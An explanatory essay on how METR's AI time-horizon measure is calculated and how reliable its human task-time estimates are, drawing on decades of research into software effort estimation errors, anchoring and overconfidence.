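# How Reliable Human Time Estimates Are as a Measure of AI Progress

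## How human time became a measure of AI capability

Human time is researchers' estimate of how long a suitably skilled person needs to complete a task used to test an AI system. If a competent programmer needs an hour to fix a bug, fixing it counts as a one-hour task, however long a machine takes. The best-known use of human time comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR summarizes each AI system's ability in a single figure called the time horizon, which is the human time of tasks that the system is expected to complete with a 50% success rate.

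METR plots the time horizons of successive systems against their release dates, and these horizons have risen exponentially since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law and that it helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development. They also point out that Moore's law tracks a physical quantity, whereas the vertical axis of METR's chart shows a statistical estimate. That estimate relies on human times, some measured and some based on people's judgement, so trust in the chart depends a good deal on trust in those times.

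### Why researchers wanted one scale

Researchers usually test AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored problems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced METR's chart, describes several weaknesses of benchmarks as a record of progress. The problems are often artificial, and benchmark makers often choose them because current systems fail at them, which biases comparisons with people. The most serious weakness is that systems reach the top of each new benchmark faster than they did the last, and scores on different benchmarks share no common unit.

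That last defect makes it impossible to compare models released years apart. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, would score zero on any test hard enough to challenge a system of 2025, and a test that GPT-2 could half pass would be too easy to measure the later system. Human time puts both on the same scale. In METR's collection of tasks, picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing custom graphics-chip code to speed up a trading program takes eight hours.

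Another way to get a common scale is item response theory, a body of statistical methods from educational testing that infers the difficulty of test items and the ability of test takers from who solved what. The research group Epoch AI uses it to merge many benchmarks into one index. Nguyen and Fithian observe that this index is broader than METR's measure, but its units have no everyday meaning. METR instead ties ability to human time, which exists outside the test and which people already understand. Nguyen and Fithian find a precedent in the Lexile Framework, which did something similar for reading.

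### From a forecasting idea to a measurement

Forecasters were the first to propose measuring AI by human working time. Kwa and colleagues trace the proposal to Richard Ngo's 2023 essay *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, and they note similar concepts in two 2020 reports. In one, Joseph Carlsmith examined how much computing power it takes to match the human brain. In the other, a draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much training it would take to produce transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Her estimate used a "horizon length", roughly how much experience a system must go through before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. This horizon described training and did not require timing people.

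Ngo's version is much closer to the present one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been a vague threshold, and Ngo attached a length of time, t, to it. A one-month AGI, for instance, outperforms most knowledgeable people who get a month of working time (about 167 hours) for the task. Ngo argued that such a system would necessarily surpass people at writing large software applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries.

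Kwa and colleagues at METR turned Ngo's definition into something they could compute, but narrowed it. They test mostly software and research tasks rather than cognitive work in general, and a system only has to reach a pass mark half the time rather than beat humans. They say that a system with a one-month time horizon on software tasks would not necessarily be a one-month AGI. People who quote their chart do not always make this distinction.

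### How the calculation works

METR pays skilled professionals to make timed attempts at tasks. It calls each attempt a baseline and the person who makes it a baseliner. The human time of a task is the geometric mean of its successful baselines. For two attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow baseliner therefore raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. The choice of average is a convention, and a different one would give different horizons. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors put the gap between the two kinds of average at about 25%.

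The AI system then attempts every task several times, about eight in the original paper. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a graded score, the researchers set a pass mark that represents human performance.

Next comes the curve. For each AI system, METR fits the formula

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the probability that the system completes a task and t is the task's human time. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), called the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure chooses the two remaining numbers, h and β, so that the curve lies as close as possible to the observed successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. So h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, the step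 from one minute to two counts for as much as the step from one hour to two.

Here is an example with invented results. A system attempts five tasks, eight times each.

| Human time of the task | Successful runs out of 8 | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 | 87.5% | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 75% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 25% | 27% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 12.5% | 12% |

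The best fit has β at about 1, with logarithms to base 2, and h at one hour, which is this system's time horizon. The same curve gives horizons at other success rates, such as about 23 minutes at 80%. Real curves fall off more gently than this one. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, although the two grew at almost the same pace.

If a second system comes out twelve months later and achieves the same success rates on tasks four times as long, its time horizon is four hours. The horizon has doubled twice in a year, so the doubling time is six months. With many systems, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date and calculates the doubling time from the slope. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates are not used to calculate h, so the exponential growth is a pattern in the results rather than a product of the formula.

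METR's method takes its curve from item response theory. A full item response model would estimate each task's difficulty from the AI systems' successes and failures, but METR derives the difficulty from the human time and treats that time as known.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not to how long the AI works alone. METR explains on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or run all night on a ten-minute task and fail.

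Combining many short tasks does not make a long one. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair brings up a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who gives such a system a two-hour job may face near-certain success or near-certain failure, and can't tell which from the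 time horizon.

METR says that the horizon does not measure the share of jobs AI can do, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do anybody's working day. Its baseliners know nothing about the particular codebase or organisation beyond what is in the task description, so they resemble a new hire or a freelancer more than an employee of five years' standing. Unlike most jobs, the tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. They come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons can be very different in other areas. A note written for METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a system to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

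### From seven months to under four

METR's first task suite, TH1, appeared in March 2025 with 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. The researchers wrote the other 66, which are single steps that take people one to 30 seconds. The oldest models could not do any of the tasks from HCAST or RE-Bench.

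On this suite, GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reached 110 minutes. That is nearly twelve doublings in about six years. The line fitted to all the leading models gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this slope more than any single model's time horizon because tasks that take humans the same time vary a lot in difficulty for AI systems. A suite that happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI raises every system's horizon together but barely changes the slope.

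The seven-month figure is now out of date. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in a version called TH1.1. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 165 days for the same period under TH1. Part of the apparent speed-up therefore came from changing the tasks. The new suite lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the AI systems themselves had not changed.

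The leading systems soon became too capable for TH1.1 to measure reliably as well. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that by early March Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

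On 20 November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates public models on work relevant to AI research. The new task suite, TH2, adds much longer tasks. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week is the top of the range that Cotra had thought likely for the end of 2026. Results were much weaker on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

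The original paper gave a doubling time of seven months for the whole period since 2019. In their coverage of the update, Faisal and Newsroom America both give the original chart's doubling time as four months, which would mean that hardly anything has changed. Four months is close to what TH1.1 gave for models since 2023. Growing from o3's 110 minutes to a 40-hour week requires about four and a half doublings, which would take over two and a half years at the old pace and 16 months at the new one.

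### Measured times and estimated times

The human time for a task can be measured or estimated. A measured time comes from timing people who did the task. An estimated time is someone's judgment, made without timing the task under standard conditions. METR uses estimates where it has no reliable measurements, for example because too few of the people who attempted the task succeeded. Some of these estimates come from experts, and others from trial runs done to check that the task worked.

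Most of the human times in TH1 came from timing people. Kwa and colleagues had baselines for 148 tasks and relied on researchers' estimates for 21. The RE-Bench tasks are a hybrid, because their human time is eight hours by design and the researchers used baseliners to measure the score that people reach in about that time. Estimates make up a larger share of TH1.1, at 29% of tasks according to Nguyen and Fithian.

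Where the estimates fall matters more than their overall share. They are concentrated among the longest tasks, because long baselines are expensive and people often fail at long tasks. TH1 had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, six of which had measured human times. TH1.1 has 31 such tasks, and METR measured human times for only five. GPT-4's time horizon of about four minutes depends on tasks whose human times were mostly measured. For a system with a horizon of 12 hours, the tasks that decide the result mostly have estimated times. TH2 includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The newest results therefore depend on tasks whose human times are the hardest to measure.

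### Three kinds of error

Some errors in human times distort the trend far more than others. The two invented systems above, a year apart, with horizons of one hour and four hours, show how.

Random error differs from task to task. Of two tasks labeled as one hour, for example, one might really take 40 minutes and the other 90. Across many tasks these errors largely cancel out, so they add more noise than bias to the result. In a test in the original paper, multiplying every task's length by a random factor drawn from the real spread of baseline times barely changed the trend.

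Constant bias multiplies every human time by the same factor. Suppose all the labels are twice as long as they should be. The first system's true horizon is then half an hour instead of one hour, and the second's is two hours instead of four, but the horizon still doubled twice in the year. Such a bias matters a great deal when estimating what a particular system can do today, but hardly affects estimates of the pace of growth. METR believes its own times are probably too long, because baseliners lack the context that professionals have in their daily work.

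Length-dependent bias is the troublesome kind because the error factor changes with the length of the task, which distorts the measured growth rate. Suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to four in a year, a doubling time of six months. If the one-hour labels are right but the "four-hour" tasks really take people eight hours, the true doubling time is four months. If those tasks really take two hours, it is a full year. Kwa and colleagues suspect an effect of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs whose human times are estimates. The annotators underestimated how long the easiest tasks take METR's contractors, which makes the horizons of weaker models look too short and the growth too fast. The doubling time on that benchmark was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

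How much this bias affects METR's chart is disputed. The author's note for METR argues that TH1 covers such a wide range of lengths, a factor of roughly 10,000, that even an error related to length would not change the long-run doubling time much. It also reports a concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that because most of the longer tasks have no baselines, a systematic mistake about them could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025. His concern seems right, and it applies more strongly to any trend that uses only the last two or three years, where the range is much narrower.

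*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in late November 2026, mostly supports METR's estimate of how fast AI is improving. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test with the public data whether METR's stronger baseliners took on the harder tasks. If they did, the human times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and AI systems have been improving faster than the chart shows.

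## Records of estimated and actual effort in software work

Most of METR's longest tasks have estimated times, and the only way to check such an estimate is to time people doing the task. Software companies routinely do something close to this when they write down an estimate before work starts and log the hours afterwards. Researchers have studied these records since the 1980s. The usual measure is the overrun, the amount by which actual effort exceeds estimated effort, as a share of the estimate. A job estimated at 100 hours that takes 130 has an overrun of 30%. Effort means hours of work, which can differ a lot from days on the calendar. Cost overruns are calculated the same way, with money in place of hours.

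### The average project overrun

*What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) reports an average overrun of about 30% for whole software projects. The figure goes back to surveys of managers compared in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003). Three surveys published between 1984 and 1992 put the typical cost overrun at 33% or 34%, and 60 to 80% of projects went over budget or schedule. Overruns don't seem to have shrunk since. *A Survey on Software Estimation in the Norwegian Industry* (Moløkken-Østvold, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2004) found an average effort overrun of 41% in interviews with managers about 52 projects.

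None of the surveys in the 2003 review used a random sample of projects. Where response rates are known, they ranged from 22.5% to 51.4%. Moløkken and Jørgensen also suspect that managers play down their own overruns. The 30% overrun is therefore a rough figure, though several independent surveys produced similar results.

*How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* (Jørgensen and Moløkken, 2006) gives good reasons not to believe the very different figures published by the Standish Group, an American consultancy. The group's 1994 *CHAOS* report gave an average cost overrun of 189%, which fell to 43% by 2002 in its later reports. That would mean the industry had learned to estimate within a decade. But the group's own breakdown of the 1994 data implies an overrun near 89%, so someone may have confused "189% of the estimate" with "189% over the estimate". The average also leaves out successful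 projects, and the questionnaire seems to have had no category for projects that came in under budget. The most serious problem is that the group had asked executives to share "failure stories". It refused to explain how it chose projects, saying that this would give its business away.

The reported improvement also looks doubtful. The average fell from 142% in 1996 to 69% in 1998, and it is hard to believe that a whole industry improved that much in two years. More likely, the later samples included fewer disastrous projects.

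Even the 30% is a poor measure of how badly programmers judge time. Jørgensen finds underestimation mainly where companies compete on price. If five firms estimate the same job and their errors cancel out, the client still picks the lowest bid, which probably comes from the firm that underestimated most. The project then overruns even though the average estimate was right. This is called the winner's curse. Jørgensen reports no tendency to underestimate in-house projects, which involve no bidding, and sometimes finds overestimation. The people who estimate benchmark tasks aren't bidding either, so adding 30% to METR's estimated times to correct for optimism would be a mistake.

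### How close estimates come on single tasks

Single work items are more comparable to benchmark tasks than whole projects are. Derek Jones, a software researcher who writes the blog Shape of Code, has collected most of the public data on them. He writes in *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* that for tasks of a few hours, 33% of estimates are accurate, 66% are within a factor of two of the actual time, and 95% are within a factor of four. A task estimated at four hours therefore has about a two in three chance of taking between two and eight hours, and about a one in twenty chance of taking less than one hour or more than 16.

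These figures come from two datasets. Jones and Cullum's *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (2019) analyses 10,266 estimates that 22 developers made between 2004 and 2014 at SiP, a company that wrote software for insurers. The developer who would do the work usually made the estimate, and the company's software locked it before work began. The other dataset, CESAW, covers 61,817 tasks from 45 projects, whose developers timed themselves with an electronic stopwatch (Jones and Nichols, *The CESAW dataset*, 2021). These were the only two sizeable public datasets of their kind until spring 2026, when the Software Excellence Alliance released records of 679,904 tasks, about a tenth of which are from CESAW (Shape of Code, *Detailed management data on 1,211 software projects*, 2026).

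Jones also received 4,271 task records from Kultrix, a small product studio in Ukraine. In *Task implementation time with/without LLM access* (2026), he reports that the studio's estimates were far more accurate than those at SiP. The studio's owner credits a clickable prototype, which the client checks before implementation starts. By then the developers have a fairly good idea of what the job involves.

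The factors of two and four come from a statistical model, not simple counts. On Shape of Code, Jones describes fitting a line to the logarithms of estimated and actual times and calculating the ranges predicted to contain 68% and 95% of tasks. He then averaged these ranges over the estimates people had made.

| Dataset | Range for 68% of tasks (actual ÷ estimated time) | Range for 95% of tasks |
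|---|---|---|
| SiP | 0.46 to 2.0 | 0.25 to 4.1 |
| CESAW | 0.29 to 2.4 | 0.1 to 6.5 |

The rule of thumb fits SiP well, but the errors in CESAW are clearly larger. One reason may be how people logged their time. SiP's developers rarely used a timer. They entered their hours at the end of the day, and the system alerted them if the total was under seven. Of the 1,525 tasks they estimated at one hour, they logged 44% as exactly one hour. For tasks estimated at a few hours, about 90% of logged times fall on a quarter-hour. Some of the "accurate" third must be tasks that actually took 50 or 70 minutes.

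Estimates cluster on round numbers even more than logged times do. Six values account for 54% of all SiP estimates, and Jones lists one, two, four and seven hours (a working day at SiP) as the established round numbers. Even when a developer knows the true time, rounding to the nearest of these can put the estimate off by a factor of up to 1.5, so rounding alone could account for a good part of a twofold error.

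People also differ in whether they overestimate or underestimate. On CESAW's inspection tasks, where developers check one another's work, the ratio of actual to estimated time varied more than tenfold between individuals after allowing for other factors. Individuals tend to err consistently in one direction, and they don't get more accurate with practice, according to Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024). If one or two people supply most of a benchmark's estimated times, their tendency becomes a constant bias that adding more tasks won't remove.

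### Short tasks, long tasks and regression to the mean

Jones finds a further pattern in almost all datasets of short in-house tasks. Developers tend to underestimate short tasks and overestimate long ones. For SiP the fitted equation is

actual = 1.1 × estimate^0.87

with both times in hours. The exponent is below 1, so actual time grows more slowly than the estimate. The two are equal at about two hours. Tasks that developers put at one hour took 1.36 hours on average, and tasks they put at 100 hours took 63.

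Jones and Cullum suggest that short tasks are underestimated because interruptions take up a larger share of them and people spend little time checking a one-hour job for pitfalls. To explain overestimates, they point out that SiP's developers learned to add 5 to 20% to their estimates, depending on complexity, because late delivery angered clients. But the same pattern can appear even when estimators have no tendency to guess high or low.

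In a hypothetical set of 600 tasks, 100 take one hour, 400 take four hours and 100 take 16 hours. An estimator gets every task wrong by a factor of two, guessing too low for half the tasks of each length and too high for the other half. The tasks are then sorted by estimate.

| Estimate | Tasks with that estimate | Average actual time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50 one-hour tasks | 1 hour |
| 2 hours | 50 one-hour and 200 four-hour tasks | 3.4 hours |
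| 8 hours | 200 four-hour and 50 sixteen-hour tasks | 6.4 hours |
| 32 hours | 50 sixteen-hour tasks | 16 hours |

Even an estimator with no bias about length will tend to make short estimates that are too short and long ones that are too long. A very long estimate is more likely than most to contain an upward error, so the actual time tends to be closer to the average. This effect is called regression to the mean. The pattern disappears when the same estimator's tasks are sorted by actual time, because at every length half the estimates are too low and half too high.

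In real studies, too, the result depends on how projects are sorted. In *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?*, Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham (2012) found that larger projects show larger percentage overruns in studies that measure size by actual cost, but smaller overruns or no change in studies that use estimated cost. A project that runs into trouble becomes expensive, so sorting by actual cost puts many overruns among the large projects. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that such field studies give no reliable evidence of a bias related to size. They put more trust in controlled experiments, which cover only small tasks and suggest, contrary to Jones's pattern, that underestimation grows with size.

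The CESAW data give some support to the statistical explanation. The exponent for single tasks is 0.85, but it rose to 0.94 when Jones and Nichols added up the tasks belonging to the same piece of work. Random errors partly cancel in a sum, so there is less regression to the mean. The task length at which estimated and actual time are equal also differs, from about 15 minutes in CESAW's single-task equation to two hours at SiP. If developers naturally switched from optimism to pessimism at a certain length, the two figures would probably be closer.

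For METR, it makes little difference whether the cause is psychological or statistical. Tasks without a measured time are sorted by their estimates, so the longest estimates will tend to be too long even if the guesses are unbiased. Random error then becomes a bias that depends on task length. The effect is weak across METR's full range, where true lengths vary far more than the errors do. It should be strongest among the longest tasks, because there are few longer ones whose underestimates could balance the overestimates. At the short end, the corresponding error is underestimation, as with the easy repairs in SWE-bench Verified.

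### Extreme overruns on large projects

A large project can overrun by far more than an average of 30% suggests. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with an average cost of about $10.5 million. Most had fairly small overruns, but a minority had enormous ones. The overruns followed a power law, in which each doubling of the overrun makes it rarer by the same factor. If one project in ten overruns by more than 100% and one in thirty by more than 200%, then one in ninety overruns by more than 400%. A bell curve fitted to the first two figures would put the chance of exceeding 400% at about one in 600.

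Earlier surveys contain hints of this. The 34% figure from the 1984 survey is the median overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues list the mean as 66.7%, and the worst project went more than 525% over budget. For half the managers surveyed, 34% would have been too high an estimate of the overrun, and for a few it would have been far too low.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the overruns to dependencies among the parts of an IT system. A fault in one component forces changes in others, which can cause further faults. They reproduced the distribution of overruns in a simulation of such chain reactions, which shows that this mechanism could produce the distribution but not that it caused the overruns in their data.

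Chain reactions of this size need a large system, and much less can go wrong when one person works for a day or a week on a self-contained task. Some benchmark tasks still go badly, but the person then tends to give up or run out of time. METR calculates measured times from successful attempts, so these cases mostly appear as failures rather than very long times.

### Expert judgment and formal models

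Formal models are an alternative to people's rough estimates. They typically calculate effort as a × size^b × an adjustment factor, where size could be the expected number of lines of code and the adjustment covers things like the team's skill. Researchers have published well over a hundred papers on such models. *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) reviewed the 16 studies that compared them with experts, and the experts were more accurate on average in ten.

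Human estimators had the advantage over formal models mainly when nobody had fitted the model to the organisation using it, or when they knew something important that the model left out. In *Software Development Effort Estimation*, a published debate with Boehm, Jørgensen gives the example of a serious conflict between a project leader and the best programmer. Everyone in the office knows the conflict will slow the work down, but the model doesn't account for it.

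Barry Boehm, who developed the Cocomo family of models, replies that ten out of 16 isn't conclusive. He is right, since a fair coin would come up heads at least ten times in 16 about 23% of the time. Boehm also doubts that estimates made for studies resemble those made at the start of real projects, and points out that models improve with better inputs. The basic version of Cocomo came within a factor of 1.3 of actual effort for 29% of the projects in its database, and a version with 15 more inputs did so for 78%. Jones objects on Shape of Code that Cocomo overfits a tiny dataset, in which case its fit to those projects is weak evidence that it would predict new ones well.

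The studies give METR no reason to replace its estimators with a formula, but they don't show that its estimators are good. Much of an expert's advantage in a company comes from knowing the codebase and who will do the work. That knowledge is of little use in estimating a benchmark's human time, which is meant to be how long any suitably skilled person without such context would take.

### From company work to fixed tasks

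A company's software project can change after somebody has estimated it, because clients add requests and developers drop features to meet a deadline. Boehm recommends having customers rank features in advance, so that developers can drop the least important if time runs short. A project that drops a third of its features may then show no overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a comparison of 42 projects in which the average effort overrun was 9% with flexible methods and 29% with sequential ones. Better estimation may explain some of the gap, but so may the freedom to change the scope. Benchmark tasks have fixed instructions and scoring, so time estimates for them don't have this source of error.

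Estimates can also influence the work. According to Parkinson's law, work expands to fill the time available, and a developer who is running late may hurry or cut corners. In CESAW, for tasks estimated at 30, 60 or 120 minutes, the most common actual time equalled the estimate. Company estimates therefore look more accurate than they would if the developers had never seen them. A baseliner who doesn't know the estimate can't work towards it, so estimates of benchmark tasks may prove less accurate when checked against baseliners' times.

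A recorded "estimate" may be a best guess, a budget or a promise with a safety margin, and Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005), in *Software effort estimation terminology*, warn that this ambiguity makes accuracy figures hard to interpret. Recorded actual hours can also be wrong. One SiP developer kept logging routine work to a task he never closed, which was estimated at 14 hours and recorded as taking 112.64. Jørgensen (2025), in *Analyzing and interpreting software development cost estimation error*, says that some error is irreducible and that the selection of projects distorts the rest. A large gap between estimate and outcome is therefore weak evidence of a bad estimator.

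The wide spread in errors on single tasks, and the round numbers and individual biases that contribute to it, are the findings most likely to carry over to the time estimates used to measure AI progress. A fixed and complete task description should narrow the spread, as the prototypes seem to have done at Kultrix. But most SiP developers estimated their own work on familiar code, which is easier than estimating how long a stranger would need. A factor of two seems a reasonable guess for the typical error in a single estimate.

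TH1.1 has 26 tasks of eight hours or more that lack measured times. If the estimates for these tasks had purely random errors of that size, the errors would mostly cancel, and the geometric mean of the task lengths would typically be off by only about 15%. But if a few people made most of the estimates, or the estimators shared a misconception about long tasks, the mean could be nearly as wrong as a single estimate.

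## Experiments on how people judge the length of a task

Company records show how far off estimates are, but they can't easily show why. In an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same task description and vary one thing, such as the wording of the question. Much of this work comes from Magne Jørgensen and colleagues at the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway. The participants are mostly professional developers, who usually estimate how long they would need themselves.

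### One person, the same task, two estimates

In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen had seven experienced consultants estimate the effort needed for changes to a web-based system, in three sessions about a month apart. Six tasks appeared twice, hidden among dozens of others so that the consultants wouldn't recognize them. This gave 42 pairs of estimates by the same person for the same task.

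The higher estimate in each pair exceeded the lower by 71% on average, with a median of 50%. The two estimates matched exactly in seven pairs, but one was at least double the other in 15. One consultant estimated a task at 80 hours and, a month later, at 30. Estimates were no more consistent for large tasks than for small ones.

These pairs come from only seven people, so they give only a rough idea of how much estimation error is noise. If the noise in each estimate is independent, a gap of this size implies that noise typically throws a single estimate off by a factor of about 1.5. That would account for a little over a third of the variance in a typical twofold error. The rest must have other sources, such as misconceptions that the estimator holds on both occasions.

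This noise partly cancels out across tasks. When Grimstad and Jørgensen summed each consultant's six tasks, the inconsistency fell from 50% to 36%.

### Anchors, wording and order

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to stay close to a number the person has just seen, even an irrelevant one. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen tested it on 410 developers from 15 companies in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*. They asked a random half of the developers whether they had written more than one line of code per hour on their last project, and the other half whether they had written fewer than 200. All the developers then estimated how many lines per hour they had actually written.

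Developers without any training in biases gave a median answer of ten lines an hour after the low number and 100 after the high one. Across all participants, the effect size was 1.19, above the 0.8 that psychologists consider large. This means the gap between the two groups' averages was 1.19 times the typical spread within a group.

Some of the developers had first attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on cognitive biases. For them the effect size was 0.72, and the median estimate after seeing the high number was 30, compared with 100 for those who had not attended. But Shepperd and colleagues did not assign the workshop at random, so differences between companies may explain part of the improvement. Even if the workshop caused all of it, a substantial bias remained.

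This experiment concerned past productivity, but anchors affect time estimates too. Science Norway reports on experiments by the psychologist Løhre with 381 professional developers. One group was asked whether a searchable library system would take less than ten hours, and then estimated 30 hours. Løhre warns that a client who suggests a low number runs a greater risk of an overrun than one who asks how long the work will take. Shepperd and colleagues describe another study in which developers' estimates moved strongly towards two months, even though the person who suggested that figure admitted having no experience with software projects.

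The form of a question affects estimates even when it suggests no answer. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-Based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik compared "how much effort is required to complete X?" with "how much can be completed in Y work-hours?" Software professionals who were asked the second question gave much lower estimates for the same work.

Comparing two tasks can distort both estimates. Jørgensen, in *Relative Estimation of Software Development Effort*, gave 69 developers descriptions of two systems. The larger had taken more than 200 hours and the smaller less than 20. Half the developers said how many fewer hours the smaller system would need than the larger, and the other half said how many more the larger would need. All of them then estimated the hours needed for the larger system.

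| Question | Median difference | Median estimate for the large system |
|---|---|---|
| How much less for the small system? | 40 hours | 64 hours |
| How much more for the large system? | 80 hours | 150 hours |

The wording alone more than doubled the estimate. Both groups also greatly underestimated the ratio between the systems, which was at least ten to one. Subtracting the difference from the estimate gives roughly 24 hours for the small system in one group and 70 in the other, which implies a ratio of between two and three to one.

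If benchmark designers compress the range of task lengths in the same way, they will label long tasks too short and short tasks too long, making AI progress look slower than it is. Regression to the mean has the opposite effect on the longest estimates, and no experiment shows which effect is stronger. Jørgensen's developers had only 20 to 30 minutes per estimate, and a single pair of systems is weak evidence for a general rule.

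The order of the estimates also matters. In a further experiment by Jørgensen, 35 developers estimated two systems that other companies had judged to need around 300 hours each. Whichever system came second got the higher estimate, typically by almost 70 hours. The effect reversed in a third experiment, where 34 developers stated one system's effort as a percentage of the other's. They put it at 78% or 70%, depending on which system served as the reference. It would therefore be hard to correct for such effects afterwards without knowing exactly how the question was asked.

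Laboratory experiments may exaggerate these biases, since Jørgensen notes that small tasks and time pressure can increase them. In *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Grimstad ran a field test, paying 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects. The length of the specification, which doesn't affect the work, had only a small effect on the estimates. Anchoring is well established, but how much it changes a careful, paid estimate is much less certain.

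### Ranges that are too narrow

An estimator can express uncertainty by giving a range instead of a single number. A 90% prediction interval is a range that should contain the actual time nine times out of ten. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken checked such ranges for about 195 activities in 13 student projects. The ranges contained the actual effort 62% of the time.

Jørgensen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which student programmers gave ranges meant to have a 98% chance of being right. The ranges were right 60% of the time, and training raised this to about 70%. Professional developers did worse in three industrial projects. They gave minimum and maximum values meant to be very likely to contain the actual effort, but these ranges contained it for 33%, 44% and 21% of activities.

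Estimators seem to pay little attention to the confidence level they are given. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 computer science students for a range for the same programming task, but gave different groups different confidence levels. The median width of the range was 0.8 times the estimate at 50% confidence and 0.7 times at 99%, although a correct 99% range should have been almost four times as wide as the 50% one. Estimators may avoid wide ranges because they look bad. One developer told the researchers that managers would read a wide range as "a total lack of competence".

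The errors in past estimates are a better guide to how far off a new estimate might be than the estimators' own confidence. In *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg suggest collecting the errors on similar completed tasks, removing the most extreme 5% at each end and applying the remaining range to the new estimate. Using the errors from 145 tasks at one software organisation, an estimate of 100 hours gets a 90% range of 57 to 151 hours. Benchmark designers could do the same with tasks that have both an estimated and a measured time.

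### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to expect their own project to go faster than similar projects did, even when they know how those went. This tendency should make time estimates too low on average, in addition to any random error.

In an experiment by Jørgensen and colleagues, 20 professionals at an e-commerce software company estimated how long a project would take, without knowing that the company had already completed it in about 2,400 hours. Their estimates ran from 220 to 2,286 hours, with an average of 1,088, so all 20 were too low. Only two of their 90% ranges contained the actual figure. The project might have gone faster if the company had done it again, so 2,400 hours isn't strictly the right answer, but most of the 90% ranges should still have included it.

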